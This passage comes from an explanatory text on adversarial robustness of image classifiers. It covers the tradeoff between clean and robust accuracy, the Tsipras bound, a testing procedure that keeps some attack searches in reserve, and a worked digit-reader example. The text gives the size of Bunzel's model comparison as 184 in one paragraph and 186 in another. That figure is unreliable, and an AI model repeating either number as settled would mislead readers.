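
### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Most repairs make a model somewhat less accurate on unchanged images. Bunzel measured this loss by comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both with maximum-norm budgets, and by 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Papers on new defences rarely report this difference because they usually compare robust models only with each other.

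Two of the 184 models in this comparison were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. Neither is strong evidence that the loss of accuracy can be avoided. Bunzel had no ordinary model with the same architecture as the first, so he compared it with a related one. The ordinary model used for the second was trained with an early recipe that developers have since improved.

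Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs can be inherent in the task. In a numerical version of their example, there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The input x₁ equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Another 900 inputs each vary randomly around 0.1 · y with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these alone predicts the class only slightly better than chance, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A search that can change each input by up to 0.2 can shift the mean of all 900 from 0.1 · y to −0.1 · y, which makes the sign of their average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

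No classifier can have the best of both here. If x₁ is right with probability p and a classifier's error rate on unchanged inputs is δ, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on unchanged inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. More data or a larger network would not help, because the limit comes from the task.

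The proof assumes that no input feature is both reliable and hard to change. People use such features in most photographs, since they recognise the object before and after the attack. A classifier that used them too would lose no accuracy, so the theorem does not show that image classifiers must become less accurate to resist attacks. The exception is when the limit on changes to an image is loose enough to let the correct label change, as the usual limit is for some CIFAR-10 images. A network that kept the original label for these would probably also misclassify genuine photographs that look like them.

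Results so far suggest that much of the loss of accuracy on unchanged images comes from limited data and network size. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on unchanged images in 2017, and Bartoldson and colleagues' reached 93.68% in 2024 and was far more robust. On ImageNet, the average accuracy of robust models on unchanged images rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, nearly halving their gap to the best ordinary model. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) also found that larger networks lost less accuracy, and suggests that still larger ones might close the gap. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy rose slightly in the repairs by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Bastani and colleagues.

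None of the 186 models in Bunzel's comparison matched the accuracy of the best ordinary model for its dataset. A developer should expect to lose some accuracy on tasks harder than recognizing digits, and should measure the loss.

Researchers sometimes combine the two accuracies into one number. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to ease the conflict between them, ranks methods by their average. One older method in its comparison has 52.1% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-100 images and 24.3% under AutoAttack, an average of 38.2%. A network with 74% and 2.4% would have the same average, despite misclassifying almost every attacked image. Bunzel reports the two figures separately for this reason.

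### A working procedure

A developer can guard against most of these errors by treating search methods the way careful developers already treat data, with some reserved for testing:

1. **Divide the searches before the first repair.** Use one for training, another for choosing between repaired models, and keep at least one for the final test. The reserved searches should work differently from the one used in training. If that is PGD with cross-entropy, a longer PGD run is a poor independent test, while the Square Attack uses no gradient at all. A search that developers consult after every change stops being independent, just as a validation set does.
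2. **Keep the test images out of training too.** Train only on failures found near training images. Once a failure near a test image has entered the training set, that image can no longer show whether the repair generalises.
3. **Search again from scratch after every repair.** The parameters have changed, so old results no longer apply. Include a search designed for the repaired model, since a new module or training method can mask the gradient in a new way.
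4. **Store every old failure as a regression test.** This is a software term for a check that a mistake already corrected has not come back. It costs one run of the model per stored input. If the model fails, the repair has not held. If it passes, failures may still lie nearby, as the Go opponents showed.
5. **Report accuracy on unchanged inputs and robust accuracy together,** with the budget, the searches used and the same figures for the model before the repair.

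The final test is likely to lower the result, as AutoAttack did for almost every published model that Croce and Hein tested.

For example, suppose the post office gets full access to its digit reader and trains it against scanner faults with PGD. It then tests the old and new versions on 10,000 digits:

| Result | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits misread | 100 | 140 |
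| Further digits broken by the search used in training | 600 | 150 |
| Further digits broken by any search, including the reserved ones | 650 | 400 |
| Robust accuracy according to the training search | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Robust accuracy according to all searches | 92.5% | 94.6% |

The repair improves robustness by 4.1 percentage points when measured with the training search, but by 2.1 points when measured with all the searches together. The new version also misreads 40 more unaltered digits.

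Whether the repair is worth it depends on how often the worst case occurs. Let q be the share of digits that arrive with the most harmful scanner fault within the budget. The repair adds 0.4 points of error on the other digits and removes 2.1 points on these, so it reduces the total number of mistakes only if

2.1 · q > 0.4 · (1 − q), or q > 16%

Real scanner faults are not chosen to fool the network, so q is almost certainly far lower. With no attacker, the post office would misdirect fewer letters by keeping the old version and cleaning its scanners. An attacker who could choose the fault for every letter would raise q towards 100%, and the repaired version would then be clearly better.
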